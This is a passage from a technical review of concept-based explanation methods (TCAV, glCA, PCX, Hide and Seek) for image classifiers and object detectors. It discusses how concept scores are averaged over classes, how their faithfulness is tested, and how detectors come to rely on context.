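Φ(κ · S / τ)

over the class. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and κ sets how steeply the vote changes. With κ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the votes are:

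| Sensitivity S | TCAV vote | α-TCAV vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.58 |
| −0.02 | 0 | 0.42 |
| −0.30 | 0 | 0.001 |

At κ = 1, the vote is the estimated probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed noise and no prior preference for either sign. For s runs, setting κ to 1/√(s − 1) gives the same expected score as averaging the runs, with no larger variance, and needs only one vector. A very large κ gives the original TCAV score.

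Schnoor and colleagues tested this on a bird classifier with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redrawn vectors per setting. The version that matches the multi-run average had the lowest variance of the four methods compared. But the ranking of the concepts barely changed, so the revision matters more for the reliability of a score than for the order of well-separated concepts. The choice of reference images had a larger effect. Scores changed considerably when the reference direction weighted each species equally instead of pooling all the birds.

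α-TCAV takes size into account only relative to the noise. If the tester uses 100 times as many images, τ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the vote for a sensitivity of 0.02 rises from 0.58 to 0.98. The concept's effect is as small as before, but its sign is now more certain. A tester who wants to know how much of the evidence comes from wheels needs a different measure.

### Averages that keep the size

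For glCA, the natural choice is the mean *concept share*. The tester divides each detection's concept relevance by the total relevance in the same layer and averages the results over the class. If wheels account for 3 of 6 units of relevance in one detection and 0.1 of 0.5 in another, the shares are 50 and 20 per cent, and their mean is 35 per cent.

One could also add up the relevance across detections before dividing, which gives 3.1 / 6.5, or 48 per cent. This gives more weight to detections with high scores. It is also safer when positive and negative relevance nearly cancel. For example, a concept relevance of 0.1 in a layer with a total of 0.01 is a share of 1,000 per cent, which would dominate a mean of shares.

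Both versions can hide opposite effects. If a concept has a share of 30 per cent in half the detections and −30 per cent in the other half, the mean share is zero. It helps to also report the spread or the fraction of detections with a positive share.

Two methods for classifiers already average the size of the contribution over a class. One is *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024), which uses a difference of means, averaged over positions, as its concept vector. For each image, it calculates integrated gradients at the chosen layer, discards the negative values, and scales the rest to add up to 1 for the highest-scoring class and to less for the others. It then weights each channel by its entry in the concept vector, multiplies each cell by its value in a map of where the concept occurs, and sums the results. The value for a class is the average over, for example, 200 images.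 Because the method discards negative values, it can't give a negative value to a concept that lowers the class score.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, use LRP instead, which makes their class average the closest relative of an averaged glCA score:

importance = average over the images of Σ M(h, w) · Σ max(v_c, 0) · R_c(h, w).

The inner sum runs over the channels c and the outer sum over the cells (h, w). M is a map of the concept's presence, with values from 0 to 1. The relevance R keeps its sign, so the result can be negative. ConEx doesn't divide by the total relevance, so a class with generally higher scores also tends to get higher values. This makes it risky to compare "wheel" for cars with "wheel" for bicycles. Expressing each value as a share of the total relevance would put both on the same scale.

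An experiment by De Santis and colleagues shows that counting signs can miss how much a classifier relies on a concept. They trained five small classifiers on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. The share of training images with a coloured tag, bearing a letter for the class, varied from none to all between classifiers. They then put the wrong tags on the test images. Accuracy fell more for classifiers that had seen more tagged images in training, which showed that they relied more on the tags. The Visual-TCAV averages followed this shift towards the tags. TCAV scores, by contrast, were high for both the objects and the tags in all four classifiers trained with tags.

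Kim and colleagues reported that TCAV scores closely matched the truth in a similar experiment with written captions, so they don't always fail this way. The TCAV score fails when two concepts both reliably raise the class score but by different amounts.

### A table of concepts and classes

The table below uses invented results for ten car detections and ten bicycle detections. For simplicity, a concept's share is zero in any detection where the concept is not visible.

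| Class | Concept | TCAV score | Detections showing the concept | Mean share in those | Mean share in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Wheel | 0.9 | 8 | 30% | 24% |
| Car | Road | 0.9 | 9 | 10% | 9% |
| Car | Handlebar | 0.2 | 1 | −10% | −1% |
| Bicycle | Wheel | 1.0 | 10 | 30% | 30% |
| Bicycle | Road | 0.6 | 4 | 5% | 2% |
| Bicycle | Handlebar | 0.9 | 5 | 40% | 20% |

"Wheel" and "road" have the same TCAV score for cars, but wheels provide more than twice as much of the evidence. TCAV scores can also be high for concepts that are often absent. Only five bicycle detections show a handlebar, but "handlebar" still scores 0.9 because a step towards that concept would raise the class score in most of the other detections too.

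The last two columns rank the concepts for bicycles differently. Handlebars contribute more than wheels when they are visible, but less over all ten detections, because half the bicycles don't show them. The average over all detections describes where the evidence comes from in this collection of images, while the average over detections that show the concept describes how much it contributes when present. Wheels contribute 30 per cent for both classes when they are visible, so the difference between 24 and 30 per cent comes entirely from how often they are visible.

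De Santis and colleagues use all images of a class for concepts that are inherently part of it, such as stripes for zebras. For concepts that appear only sometimes, they use only the images that show them. For churches, they measure "pews" and "fresco" on interiors and "steeple" on exteriors, so that the result doesn't depend on how often a concept appears. Elisha and colleagues average over all images of the class, but their experiments included only concepts that appear in at least 15 per cent of them. If two concepts contribute equally when visible, one that appears in 15 per cent of the images therefore gets a sixth of the value of one that appears in 90 per cent.

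Averaging only over objects where the concept is visible requires labels that show where the concept is, such as Broden's masks. Using the concept vector to find the images would be circular, because any wheels it misses would drop out of the average, which would make the concept look more important. The selected images also differ from the rest in other ways. For example, cars with visible wheels are more often seen from the side, so their average describes side views better than cars in general.

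For a detector, the tester must also decide which boxes to count as cars. An average over only successful detections leaves out the cars that the detector missed, perhaps because their wheels were hidden. The tester can include these with Mikriukov and colleagues' method of finding the best raw box for a missed object. False detections belong in a separate average, since the tester can learn little about how the detector recognises real cars from a mailbox it mistakes for one. A photograph of a car park with 40 cars will outweigh dozens of other photographs unless the tester averages within each image first.

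### A baseline for the shares

A TCAV score can be compared with its neutral value of 0.5, but a share of 9 per cent for "road" is hard to judge without a baseline. With the virtual-layer formula, the shares along 512 perpendicular directions add up to 100 per cent, so a random direction receives 1/512 on average, or about 0.2 per cent.

This baseline is probably too low. Vectors computed from photographs tend to point in directions along which the activations vary a lot, and such directions can carry far more relevance than most. A fairer comparison uses random vectors, each computed from two sets of random photographs with the same method and number of images as the concept vector. The tester calculates each random vector's mean share over the same detections. If 20 out of 100 random vectors reach 9 per cent or more, the result for "road" is unremarkable. If none does, the result is unlikely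 to be due to chance, though the vector may still represent something other than roads.

### What the "wheel" ranking implies for an average

Motzkus and colleagues found that the concept vector for "wheel" in a late layer of SSD doesn't respond to all wheels in the same way, which makes an average harder to interpret. When they sorted images by their ratio of concept use, images with similar ratios tended to show wheels of similar size and orientation, on similar types of vehicle. They concluded that the vectors capture particular appearances of a concept more than its full meaning. They also found that the Net2Vec vectors tended to favour large wheels, and attributed this to the coarse resolution of the training masks.

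This finding comes from looking at sorted images, without a measured correlation, so it doesn't show how strong the pattern is. It still affects how to read a class average. Suppose half the cars appear from the side, with a 40 per cent share for "wheel", and half from the front, with a 2 per cent share. The mean of 21 per cent describes neither group. Comparing v · a between the two groups would help show whether the vector misses wheels seen from the front.

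The problem is worse when comparing classes. If trucks fill more of the picture than cars, their wheels also appear larger. A vector that responds more strongly to large wheels will then give "truck" a higher share, even if the detector relies on wheels equally for both classes. Grouping the detections by wheel size and orientation before averaging would reveal such differences.

### Splitting a class into strategies

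Grouping by size or orientation works only if the tester already knows which differences matter. Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), a method for classifiers, finds groups automatically. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues developed it in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) because a network may recognise one class in several ways, for example when flamingos are photographed from different distances or angles.

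PCX describes each prediction by a list of relevances, one for each channel. It collects these lists for all training images of a class and fits a *Gaussian mixture model*, which describes the data as a number of overlapping bell-shaped clusters:

p(r) = λ₁ · N(r; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂ · N(r; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Here r is the list of relevances. Each cluster has a weight λ, a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes its spread, and the weights add up to 1. Each cluster represents a *strategy*, and its mean is the *prototype*. Since the mean is a list of numbers, PCX illustrates it with the closest training image. The tester chooses the number of clusters.

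For a new prediction, PCX finds the most likely cluster and subtracts that cluster's prototype from the prediction's concept relevances. Large positive differences mark concepts the network used more than usual, and large negative ones mark concepts it used less. If the prediction is unlikely under every cluster, PCX flags it as an outlier.

In classifiers trained on ImageNet, some prototypes revealed problems that a class average would have obscured. Dreyer and colleagues found a cluster of tigers in the class "tiger cat" and one of buses in "passenger car", both caused by wrong labels. Other clusters showed cats in boxes or buckets and dogs with tennis balls, which suggested that the network used these objects as shortcuts.

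Heydari and colleagues were the first to apply PCX to a detector. They trained a YOLOv6 model on 435 drone images of the flooded Ahr valley in Germany, after pre-training it on other drone images. For each car it detected in the training images, they used LRP to calculate the relevance of every channel in one layer, added it up over the grid, and grouped the resulting lists into four clusters:

| Prototype | Cars in the cluster | Concepts used |
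|---|---|---|
| 0 | White passenger cars | White vehicle parts |
| 1 | Dark passenger cars | Dark vehicle parts |
| 2 | Red ambulances | Red vehicle parts |
| 3 | Various blurry cars | Less use of the common concepts |

The detector had learned a single class "car", without labels for these types. An average over the class would therefore mix white, dark and red vehicle parts in proportions depending on how many cars of each colour the images contained.

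The blurry cars made up 11 per cent of the training samples. Their prototype had a cosine similarity of −0.98 with the average of the whole class, so it pointed in almost the opposite direction. Heydari and colleagues see this as a sign of poor data quality and suggest warning users when a new detection falls into this cluster. Low confidence may be a simpler explanation for the reversal. If a detection has a confidence below 50 per cent, LRP starts from a negative score, so the relevances add up to a negative total. Blurry cars could well have such scores. Either way, including them in a class average would cancel some of the relevance of the other cars.

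The choice of layer probably influenced the result too. The clusters come from a layer in the stem, the first block of the network, where channels mostly respond to simple features such as colours and edges. Clusters from a deeper layer might separate cars by viewpoint or visible parts instead. The clustering was also set to produce four clusters, so the study doesn't show that the detector has exactly four ways of recognising cars.

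Heydari and colleagues also used the prototypes to examine the roof window that the detector had mistaken for a white car. The "white vehicle side windows" channel had much higher relevance for this detection than in the nearest prototype, and PCX flagged the detection as an outlier. The channel's rank alone would not have raised suspicion, because it might also rank first for a real white car. This one example doesn't show how many false detections the method would catch, or how many real cars it would flag by mistake.

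PCX could also work with named concepts. Dreyer and colleagues defined it for concept vectors in general but used single channels in their experiments. A tester could describe each car by its relevances for "wheel", "road" and "headlight", cluster these lists into strategies, and give each strategy its own row in the class table.

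## How well the scores match what the detector computes

A table of concepts and classes is useful only if it is *faithful*, meaning its numbers match what the network computes. This is hard to test because nobody knows the correct numbers for a trained detector. Researchers have instead checked whether a concept's relevance falls where the concept appears in the image, and whether the class score drops when they remove what the explanation marks as important. In detectors, these tests cover single detections. Tests of concept scores for whole classes have mostly used image classifiers, because researchers can design the training images so that the correct answer is known.

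### Localisation

Motzkus and colleagues tested whether a glCA explanation for "wheel" actually marks wheels. They started LRP from SSD's whole output, traced the concept relevance back to the pixels, and compared it with Broden's masks:

localisation = positive relevance inside the concept's mask / all positive relevance.

If 60 of 100 units of positive relevance fall on the wheels and the other 40 on the bodywork and road, the localisation score is 0.6. The test covered the concepts "ear", "eye", "plant" and "wheel" in several layers of SSD's backbone and in the extra layers that follow it.

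For most concepts, Net2Vec had the highest score in its best layer. This is partly because only Net2Vec learns from masks, and the test measures agreement with masks. Pattern CAVs scored much lower than the other two methods in most layers, since their maps also marked other parts of the object and any background that tends to appear with the concept. But pattern CAVs did best for "plant", for which the other two methods failed to find a good vector.

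The test also helps with choosing a layer. All the methods scored best in roughly the same range of layers, which suggests that SSD encodes the concepts most clearly there. For Net2Vec, the layers with good training scores also had good localisation, but for classifier CAVs, accuracy on held-out images did not predict localisation. A tester who picks the layer with the most accurate classifier may therefore get a vector that marks the wrong pixels.

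Localisation scores for different concepts are hard to compare because they depend on how much of the image each concept covers. Relevance scattered evenly over an image is useless as an explanation, but it would score 0.05 for wheels covering 5 per cent of the image and 0.4 for plants covering 40 per cent.

A more serious difficulty, which Motzkus and colleagues acknowledge, is that the test assumes the detector recognises a concept from the concept itself. A detector could infer wheels partly from the bodywork above them. A faithful explanation would then mark the bodywork and get a low score, while an explanation that wrongly marked only the wheels would get a high one. A low score can therefore mean that the vector is poor or that the detector uses the surroundings. Covering the wheels and checking whether the activations still point along the "wheel" vector would help distinguish these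 cases.

Localisation is also weak evidence of how a concept relates to a class. Because LRP started from the whole output, a perfect localisation score would show that the explanation finds wheels, but not that wheels raise the detector's score for "car".

### Removing pixels

Removal tests come closer to measuring what the detector uses. Motzkus and colleagues ranked an image's pixels by glCA relevance for one detection and one concept, then removed them in that order while recording the detection's class score. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly.

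For "eye" and "wheel" in SSD, removing the pixels marked by the concept maps lowered the class score much faster than removing random pixels. Pattern CAVs did especially well on this test, although they had done poorly on localisation. Motzkus and colleagues suggest that these vectors encode more of the context, so their maps mark pixels that matter for the object in general.

For example, suppose an image has 100 pixels, of which 10 show wheels, 40 show the rest of the car and 50 show the background. A pattern CAV might give the wheels high relevance, the rest of the car a little, and the background none. Removing pixels one at a time, from most to least relevant, would then delete the whole car within 50 steps. A Net2Vec vector might give the wheels high relevance, the background none, and the rest of the car negative relevance because it is not a wheel. Removal would then delete the wheels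 and the background first, so after 60 steps the rest of the car would remain and the score for "car" could still be high.

Net2Vec's results fit this pattern. In the first steps, the class score dropped about as fast with Net2Vec's vectors as with the others, but it then stayed noticeably higher. In one layer the cause was probably different, since Net2Vec had not found a suitable vector there.

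The class score is a poor basis for choosing between concept vectors because a map can do well by covering anything that supports the detection. An ordinary LRP heatmap, which uses no concept, should also do well. Beating random pixels shows that glCA's relevance is related to the detection, but a "wheel" map could also beat them by marking the whole car.

Motzkus and colleagues therefore recorded two further quantities for a late layer of SSD during removal. The localisation score fell steeply in the first steps. The fraction of the layer's relevance that did not lie along the concept vector also changed most in the first steps and approached 1, so hardly any concept relevance remained. They conclude that the explanations are faithful to the concept as the layer encodes it, and to the detector's use of it.

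The first conclusion has better support than the second. The test is partly circular because the same vector and LRP rules determine both which pixels to remove and how much concept relevance is left. A vector trained on two random sets of photographs might also pass, since removing the pixels that carry relevance along any direction should reduce the relevance along that direction. Repeating the test with random vectors would show how much of the effect is specific to wheels. Removing the same number of pixels from the bodywork would be another useful control, and should lower the class score but raise the concept share of the wheels.

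### Switching channels off and on

Dreyer and colleagues tested L-CRP by removing channels instead of pixels. For one detection, they added up each channel's relevance over the grid, then set the channels of a layer to zero one by one, starting with the most relevant. After each step they measured the change in the class score. They also ran the test in reverse, setting all the channels to zero and restoring the most relevant ones first.

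The first test measures the area over the curve, which amounts to the average drop in the score. For example, setting three channels to zero one at a time might lower a score of 5 to 3, 2 and 1 in one order, and to 4.5, 3.5 and 1 in another. The average drops are 3 and 2, so the first order puts the important channels earlier.

The table gives averages over 100 randomly chosen predictions and about 20 layers per detector. Higher values are better for both switching off and switching on. The last two columns give the percentage of a layer's channels that together account for 80 per cent of the attribution.

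| Channels ranked by | Off, YOLOv5 | Off, YOLOv6 | On, YOLOv5 | On, YOLOv6 | Channels for 80%, YOLOv5 | Channels for 80%, YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 2.39 | 1.45 | 2.78 | 1.37 | 35.1 | 22.5 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 2.02 | 1.34 | 2.60 | 1.72 | 41.5 | 17.8 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.46 | 1.65 | 53.0 | 21.9 |
| Gradient | 1.81 | 1.09 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 37.0 | 27.3 |
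| Maximum activation | 1.46 | 0.83 | 2.15 | 1.15 | 68.3 | 44.4 |
| Mean activation | 1.43 | 1.00 | 2.09 | 1.35 | 54.3 | 49.2 |

In the tests that switched channels off, every LRP rule beat both kinds of activation in both detectors. With the epsilon rule, the average drop was 64 per cent larger than with maximum activation in YOLOv5 and 75 per cent larger in YOLOv6. This is the best evidence so far that relevance in a detector tracks what the class score depends on.

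The evidence from switching channels on is weaker. In YOLOv6, the epsilon rule scored 1.37, barely above mean activation at 1.35, and the gradient did worse than both. The gamma rule was clearly ahead at 1.72. Dreyer and colleagues explain that the epsilon rule and the gradient describe how the score responds to small changes, so they do best while most of the network is intact. Once many channels are off, the gamma and z-plus rules often do better because they filter out noise.

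Results also varied strongly between layers because shortcut connections let information bypass some of them. A good average for YOLOv6 therefore doesn't guarantee a good result in the layer a tester chooses.

The last two columns show how many channels a person would have to examine to understand most of an explanation. In a layer with 512 channels, 17.8 per cent is about 91 channels and 49.2 per cent is about 252. Relevance shortens the list, but even 91 channels are too many to inspect for every detection. Because the evidence for a typical detection is spread across so many channels, one "wheel" channel is unlikely to contain everything that wheels contribute.

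Dreyer and colleagues also measured how much each channel's attribution varies between predictions of the same class. In YOLOv6 the variation was 0.94 with the epsilon rule, 0.56 with gamma and 0.39 with z-plus. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of detections, so the epsilon rule would need nearly six times as many detections as z-plus for an equally precise class average. Some of this variation may be real, because a detector can recognise one class in several ways. Activations varied least, at 0.22 for the maximum, but they were also the least faithful in tests that switched channels off, so low variation doesn't show that a score is correct.

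Heydari and colleagues repeated both tests in 2026 on the YOLOv6 model that finds cars in drone images of floods, using 100 validation samples and every eighth of its 136 convolutional layers. The best results came from the epsilon rule, the gradient and Grad-CAM, which weights each channel by its average gradient. Activation was only slightly better than a random order. These results extend the earlier finding to a different kind of image, and they come closer to describing a class because they concern only cars. The replication is not independent, because both teams were from Fraunhofer HHI and the detectors belong to the same family.

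Heydari and colleagues also point out that the best rule depends on the test. The epsilon rule does best when researchers switch channels off, while z-plus tends to do better when they compare heatmaps with object masks. glCA used the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, which amounts to z-plus, in the backbones of its detectors. That choice may help its heatmaps more than its concept shares, but nobody appears to have checked this by switching channels off in SSD or Faster R-CNN.

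All of these removal tests check only the order in which an explanation ranks channels, not how much relevance it gives each one. If an explanation gave the top channel ten times as much relevance, the tests would still zero the channels in the same order and give the same result. They therefore support the claim that one channel matters more than another for a detection, but they don't confirm that wheels provide 30 per cent of the evidence. The tests also cover only single channels. Testing a concept vector in the same way would mean subtracting the "wheel" direction from the activations and comparing the drop in the class score with the concept relevance.

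### Unnatural inputs

Removing part of an image means replacing it with something else. A black patch over a tyre is still dark and may still be round, so the concept can remain in the image after the tyre is covered. A grey rectangle in the middle of a car is unlike anything in the training images, so the class score may fall because the image is unusual rather than because a wheel is missing.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 heatmap methods on a ResNet50 image classifier by deleting the most important pixels from over 2,000 images. The ranking of the methods changed depending on what replaced the deleted pixels.

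It has been proved that two tests of an explanation can favor different rankings even for a linear model. Suppose the score is 2x₁ + x₂ for an image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Replacing a pixel with zero lowers the score by 2 for the first pixel and by 3 for the second, so the best explanation under this test ranks the second pixel higher. Adding random noise to a pixel changes the score in proportion to the pixel's weight, so under this test the first pixel matters twice as much as the second. Both tests are correct, but the first measures how much a pixel's value contributes to the score, and the second measures how sensitive the score is to changes in that value.

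Inserting pixels into an empty image gave more stable rankings, but for a bad reason: about 80 per cent of the insertion score built up while the images were still far from natural, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly natural images. None of the existing fills that Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information and kept the image natural. With most fills, the classifier confidently predicted a class even when the image contained only the fill.

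*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) likewise reports that deleting pixels, blurring them or replacing them with the average colour often makes classifiers give predictions unrelated to the image. Insertion and deletion also measure only the output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a model may reach the same output for an altered image through different internal steps, so the score can recover for the wrong reasons. In its experiments, black images with no content produced high confidence.

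Repeating the test with another fill is a partial remedy. *MambaLIFT* (2026), a study of heatmaps for a newer type of image classifier, chose the average colour as its main fill in advance, then repeated the test on the same 1,000 images with a blur. Conclusions that hold for both fills are less likely to be an artefact of either one.

Switching channels off avoids having to choose a colour, but it still puts the layer in an unnatural state. One inactive channel is normal, but a real photograph probably never leaves half of a layer's channels inactive. The first few steps of a removal test are therefore the most trustworthy. A test that switches channels on starts with the whole layer inactive, so its early steps are the least natural, even though they matter most for the score.

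### Classifiers with a planted answer

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a dataset in which only one feature can identify each class. Pahde and colleagues did this with FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds. They defined each of ten classes by one part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape or a red wing. Because they chose the other parts at random, a classifier that recognises a class must use the part that defines it.

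In one experiment, three image classifiers were trained on 500 images per class, and the TCAV score of each class was calculated for its defining part. A score of 0.5 means no consistent effect, so the results were reported as the distance from 0.5, which can be at most 0.5. Pattern CAVs reached this maximum in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while vectors from four kinds of linear classifier did not. Maps of the sensitivity in each cell showed why. For one wing, the VGG16 map based on a CAV from a linear classifier was positive on the wing, but negative noise elsewhere outweighed this, so a part the network needed appeared to count against the class.

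In ResNet18, every type of vector reached the maximum score. The sensitivity was spread over all 49 cells of the last layer instead of concentrating on the part, so noise in irrelevant places mattered less. The perfect scores therefore don't show that the vectors located the concept.

This test is directly relevant to class-level scores, but it is lenient. Distance from 0.5 ignores the sign, so a vector that showed the defining part lowering the class output for every bird would also get the best possible result. The experiment also didn't check whether parts that the network ignores get a score near 0.5. Pahde and colleagues examined that case only in a two-channel simulation. The model's weights were (1, −1) and the concept moved the activations along (1, 1), so adding the concept left the output unchanged. The pattern CAV correctly gave a sensitivity of zero for every noise direction,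 while the classifier CAV's sensitivity changed with the noise direction.

In another experiment, they planted timestamps on 1 per cent of the melanoma images in a skin lesion dataset, and the classifiers learned to use them. They then retrained each network with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp CAV. If the CAV matches the direction the network uses for timestamps, the penalty should stop the network from relying on them. With timestamps on every test image, VGG16's accuracy rose from 28 to 69 per cent with the pattern CAV, but only to 36 per cent with a support vector machine's CAV. ResNet18 improved from 54 to 73 per cent with the pattern CAV, although its accuracy on clean images fell from 84 to 76 per cent.

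These results favour pattern CAVs for measuring sensitivity, whereas glCA's localisation results went against them. Both findings can hold because the datasets differ. In FunnyBirds, the other parts vary at random, so nothing else consistently appears with a red wing, and the pattern CAV, which is a difference of averages, isolates the wing. In Broden's photographs, wheels appear with cars and streets, so the pattern CAV includes those too. The scenes that a COCO-trained detector processes are more like Broden's.

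### Comparing class scores with masked images

Natural photographs contain no planted concept that the detector is known to use, so a test needs another standard. *LG-CAV* (2024) introduced "concept-to-class accuracy" for classifiers, which checks whether a concept vector points in a similar direction to the gradient of a related class. It uses a language model to compare the names of concepts and classes and determine which are related. The standard therefore comes from word meanings and not from the network. If a network recognised cars by the road, a vector that correctly linked "road" to "car" would gain nothing, while one that linked "wheel" to "car" would score well.

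Scores can be compared with how the network's predictions change when a concept is masked. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) blacked out a concept in 100 images, measured the average fall in the predicted probability of a class, and treated this as the true effect. They did this for 52 pairs of concepts and classes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and for 2,060 pairs in COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with added labels for backgrounds such as grass and sky. They then used rank correlation to compare how several methods' scores ordered the pairs with the order given by the true effects. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

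The table gives the range over three classifiers: ResNet-18, ViT-B-16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. PCBM trains a simple substitute model on named concepts and takes each concept's importance from that model's weights. The PCBM range also covers three ways of computing the concepts.

| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.421 to 0.615 | 0.257 to 0.342 |
| PCBM | 0.142 to 0.291 | 0.018 to 0.214 |
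| TCAV | 0.192 to 0.319 | 0.030 to 0.117 |

On COCO-Stuff, whose images resemble those that detectors learn from, TCAV's ranking was almost unrelated to the measured effects. This is a reason for caution about filling a table of concepts and classes with TCAV scores, but the comparison favours the new method, Hide and Seek. Hide and Seek uses a model trained on images and text to find 50 pictures of a concept, hides the matching patches, and averages the fall in probability. It therefore measures the effect of removing a concept, as does the standard it is judged against. TCAV measures the effect of adding a little of the concept, and the two effects can differ in a network whose response has levelled off. TCAV's vectors for COCO-Stuff also came from Broden's images, while Hide and Seek took its pictures from COCO-Stuff.

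Tokas and colleagues anticipated the first objection and ran a test that doesn't use masks as its standard. They added a block, coloured by class, to the training images at eleven rates from 0 to 100 per cent, and trained a separate classifier at each rate. The more a classifier relied on the block, the less it should have relied on real concepts, so the average size of the concept scores should have fallen. Hide and Seek followed the expected trend, with correlations of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant. This makes it harder to dismiss the main result as circular, but because the test uses only the average over all concepts, it can't show whether any particular concept got the right score.

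The standard always uses black as the fill, so it may understate the effect of dark concepts such as black hair. For COCO-Stuff, software drew the concept outlines, and its mistakes carry over into the effects treated as true.

Tokas and colleagues dropped 27 of the 170 concepts in their copy of Broden, including "eye", "mouth" and "bumper", because they were so badly labelled. Their copy had been repackaged with cropped images, so the original masks that Motzkus and colleagues used for "eye" may be sound. Looking through the example images before training a vector is still an easy precaution.

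The same comparison would work for a detector. A tester could calculate the mean concept share of "wheel" for "car", then mask the wheels on many cars and measure the average fall in the class score. Repeating this for other pairs would show whether concept share and score drop rank the pairs in the same order. Dreyer and colleagues have checked a few suspicious associations by intervening in the image or the network, but no published study appears to have made this comparison for a whole table of concepts and classes in a detector.

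## What the scores have shown about detectors' associations

Nobody has published a full table of concepts and classes for a detector, but studies have used concept relevance to find particular associations. Many of these involve the class "person", because people in COCO images ride horses, fly kites and stand on surfboards. Whether such an association is a fault depends partly on how the concept relates to the object.

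### Parts, accompanying objects and scenery

A concept can be a *part* of the object (a wheel on a car), an *accompanying object* (the surfboard under a surfer) or *scenery* (the track under a train). *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives an example of scenery from CLIP, a model of images and text that the study used as an image classifier, not as a detector. For pictures with railway tracks in the background, CLIP's most frequent answers included "locomotive" and "bullet train", even when the labelled object had nothing to do with railways.

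An object keeps its parts wherever it appears. A car in a desert still has wheels, so a detector that relies on wheels can still find it. But a person can appear without a surfboard, and a track is often empty. A detector that relies on surfboards to find people may have learned a *shortcut*, meaning evidence that works in the training photographs but fails when the surroundings change.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a feature spurious if it helps to predict a concept without being causally necessary for it. Taken strictly, this definition would include many object parts, since a car without wheels is still a car. Asking whether the feature moves with the object distinguishes wheels from roads more clearly. Parts can also mislead a detector. YOLOv6, for example, mistook a roof window for a white car because of a resemblance rather than because of a car's usual surroundings.

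### When context is legitimate evidence

It is reasonable for a detector to use context if the object itself is unclear and the association also holds where the detector will work. Dreyer and colleagues report that 97 per cent of surfboards in COCO's training images appear with a person. Suppose a blurred shape is equally likely to be a surfboard or a plank, and 40 per cent of planks appear with a person. If the picture includes a person, the probability of a surfboard rises from 50 per cent to 97 / (97 + 40), or 71 per cent. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 3 / (3 + 60), or about 5 per cent.

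Treating a person standing on the board as evidence of a surfboard is reasonable on a beach, but it would lead the detector to miss many boards in a surf shop, where most stand against a wall. A detector should also need less context when the object is clear. If it misses a surfboard that is in focus and fully visible because nobody is standing on it, it has given the context too much weight.

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) measured how much current detectors depend on context. It took COCO images with a single labelled object from one of 30 classes and replaced the background with another natural scene with no detectable objects. The number of missed objects rose by 90 per cent in Deformable DETR, 159 per cent in YOLO26 and 227 per cent in Faster R-CNN, with two newer transformer detectors in between.

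Pasting an object onto a new background can look unnatural, so they also examined 36,335 objects in unaltered COCO photographs. They ranked these by how strongly each object's class o goes with its type of scene s, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[P(o, s) / (P(o) · P(s))] / (−log P(o, s)).

P(o, s) is the fraction of images that show both object o and scene s. The association score is 0 if the object and scene occur together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they only occur together. "Pizza" scores 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

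When objects were divided into fifths by how typical their scenes were, the detectors missed 29 to 66 per cent more objects in the least typical fifth than in the middle fifth, and 8 to 23 per cent more in the most typical fifth. The increase in the most typical fifth is surprising if context simply helps detection. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that the detectors have learned narrow expectations about familiar scenes, for example about lighting or scale, and do worse when an object only partly meets them. Another possible explanation is that typical scenes are more crowded or contain smaller objects, which would make detection harder.

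Their results also suggest that explanations based on the class score are incomplete. On the least compatible new backgrounds, the fraction of objects with at least one well-placed raw box fell by 22.5 per cent. Where such a box remained, its confidence fell by only 3.3 per cent on average. Context therefore affects whether a detector forms a usable box, and a study that explains only successful detections will miss much of this effect.

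Changing the whole background doesn't show which features in it mattered. Concept relevance can help to identify them.

### Surfboards, stop signs and skis

Motzkus and colleagues used glCA to test whether SSD relies on accompanying objects to detect people. They learned Net2Vec vectors for "surfboard", "stop sign" and "skis" in a late layer of the backbone, then used them to make glCA heatmaps for single detections of "person".

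In the images they show, positive relevance is concentrated on the surfboard, the stop sign or the skis. They conclude that the detector uses these objects as evidence for "person", although none of them is needed to recognise a person.

The evidence is a few example images, which show that such cases exist but not whether they make up 2 or 80 per cent of the detections of people with surfboards. The images also don't show how large the effect is. Because the projection is designed to pick out surfboards, a map can concentrate on the board even if the board supplies very little of the evidence for the detection. If the colours are scaled to the strongest pixel in each map, a concept share of 0.5 per cent can look the same as one of 20 per cent.

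A mean concept share over many detections would answer both questions, but it should be reported separately for people with surfboards, because only 5 per cent of the people in COCO's training images appear with one. If surfboards supplied 20 per cent of the evidence for those people and none for the rest, the class average would be 1 per cent.

The sign of the relevance also needs checking, because a negative weight in the concept vector can make relevance against "person" look positive. If the surfboard also has positive relevance in the ordinary LRP map, it probably does support the detection.

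### The context score

Dreyer and colleagues put a number on the use of surroundings. Their *context score* is the fraction of a concept's positive relevance that falls outside the detected object's box, averaged over n detections:

C = (1/n) · Σ (positive relevance outside the box / all positive relevance).

In L-CRP, each concept is a channel. Suppose a channel has 10 units of positive relevance for one person, 8 of them outside the person's bounding box. For two other people, 3 of 4 units and 1 of 4 units fall outside their boxes. The context score is the mean of the three fractions, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.25, which is 0.6.

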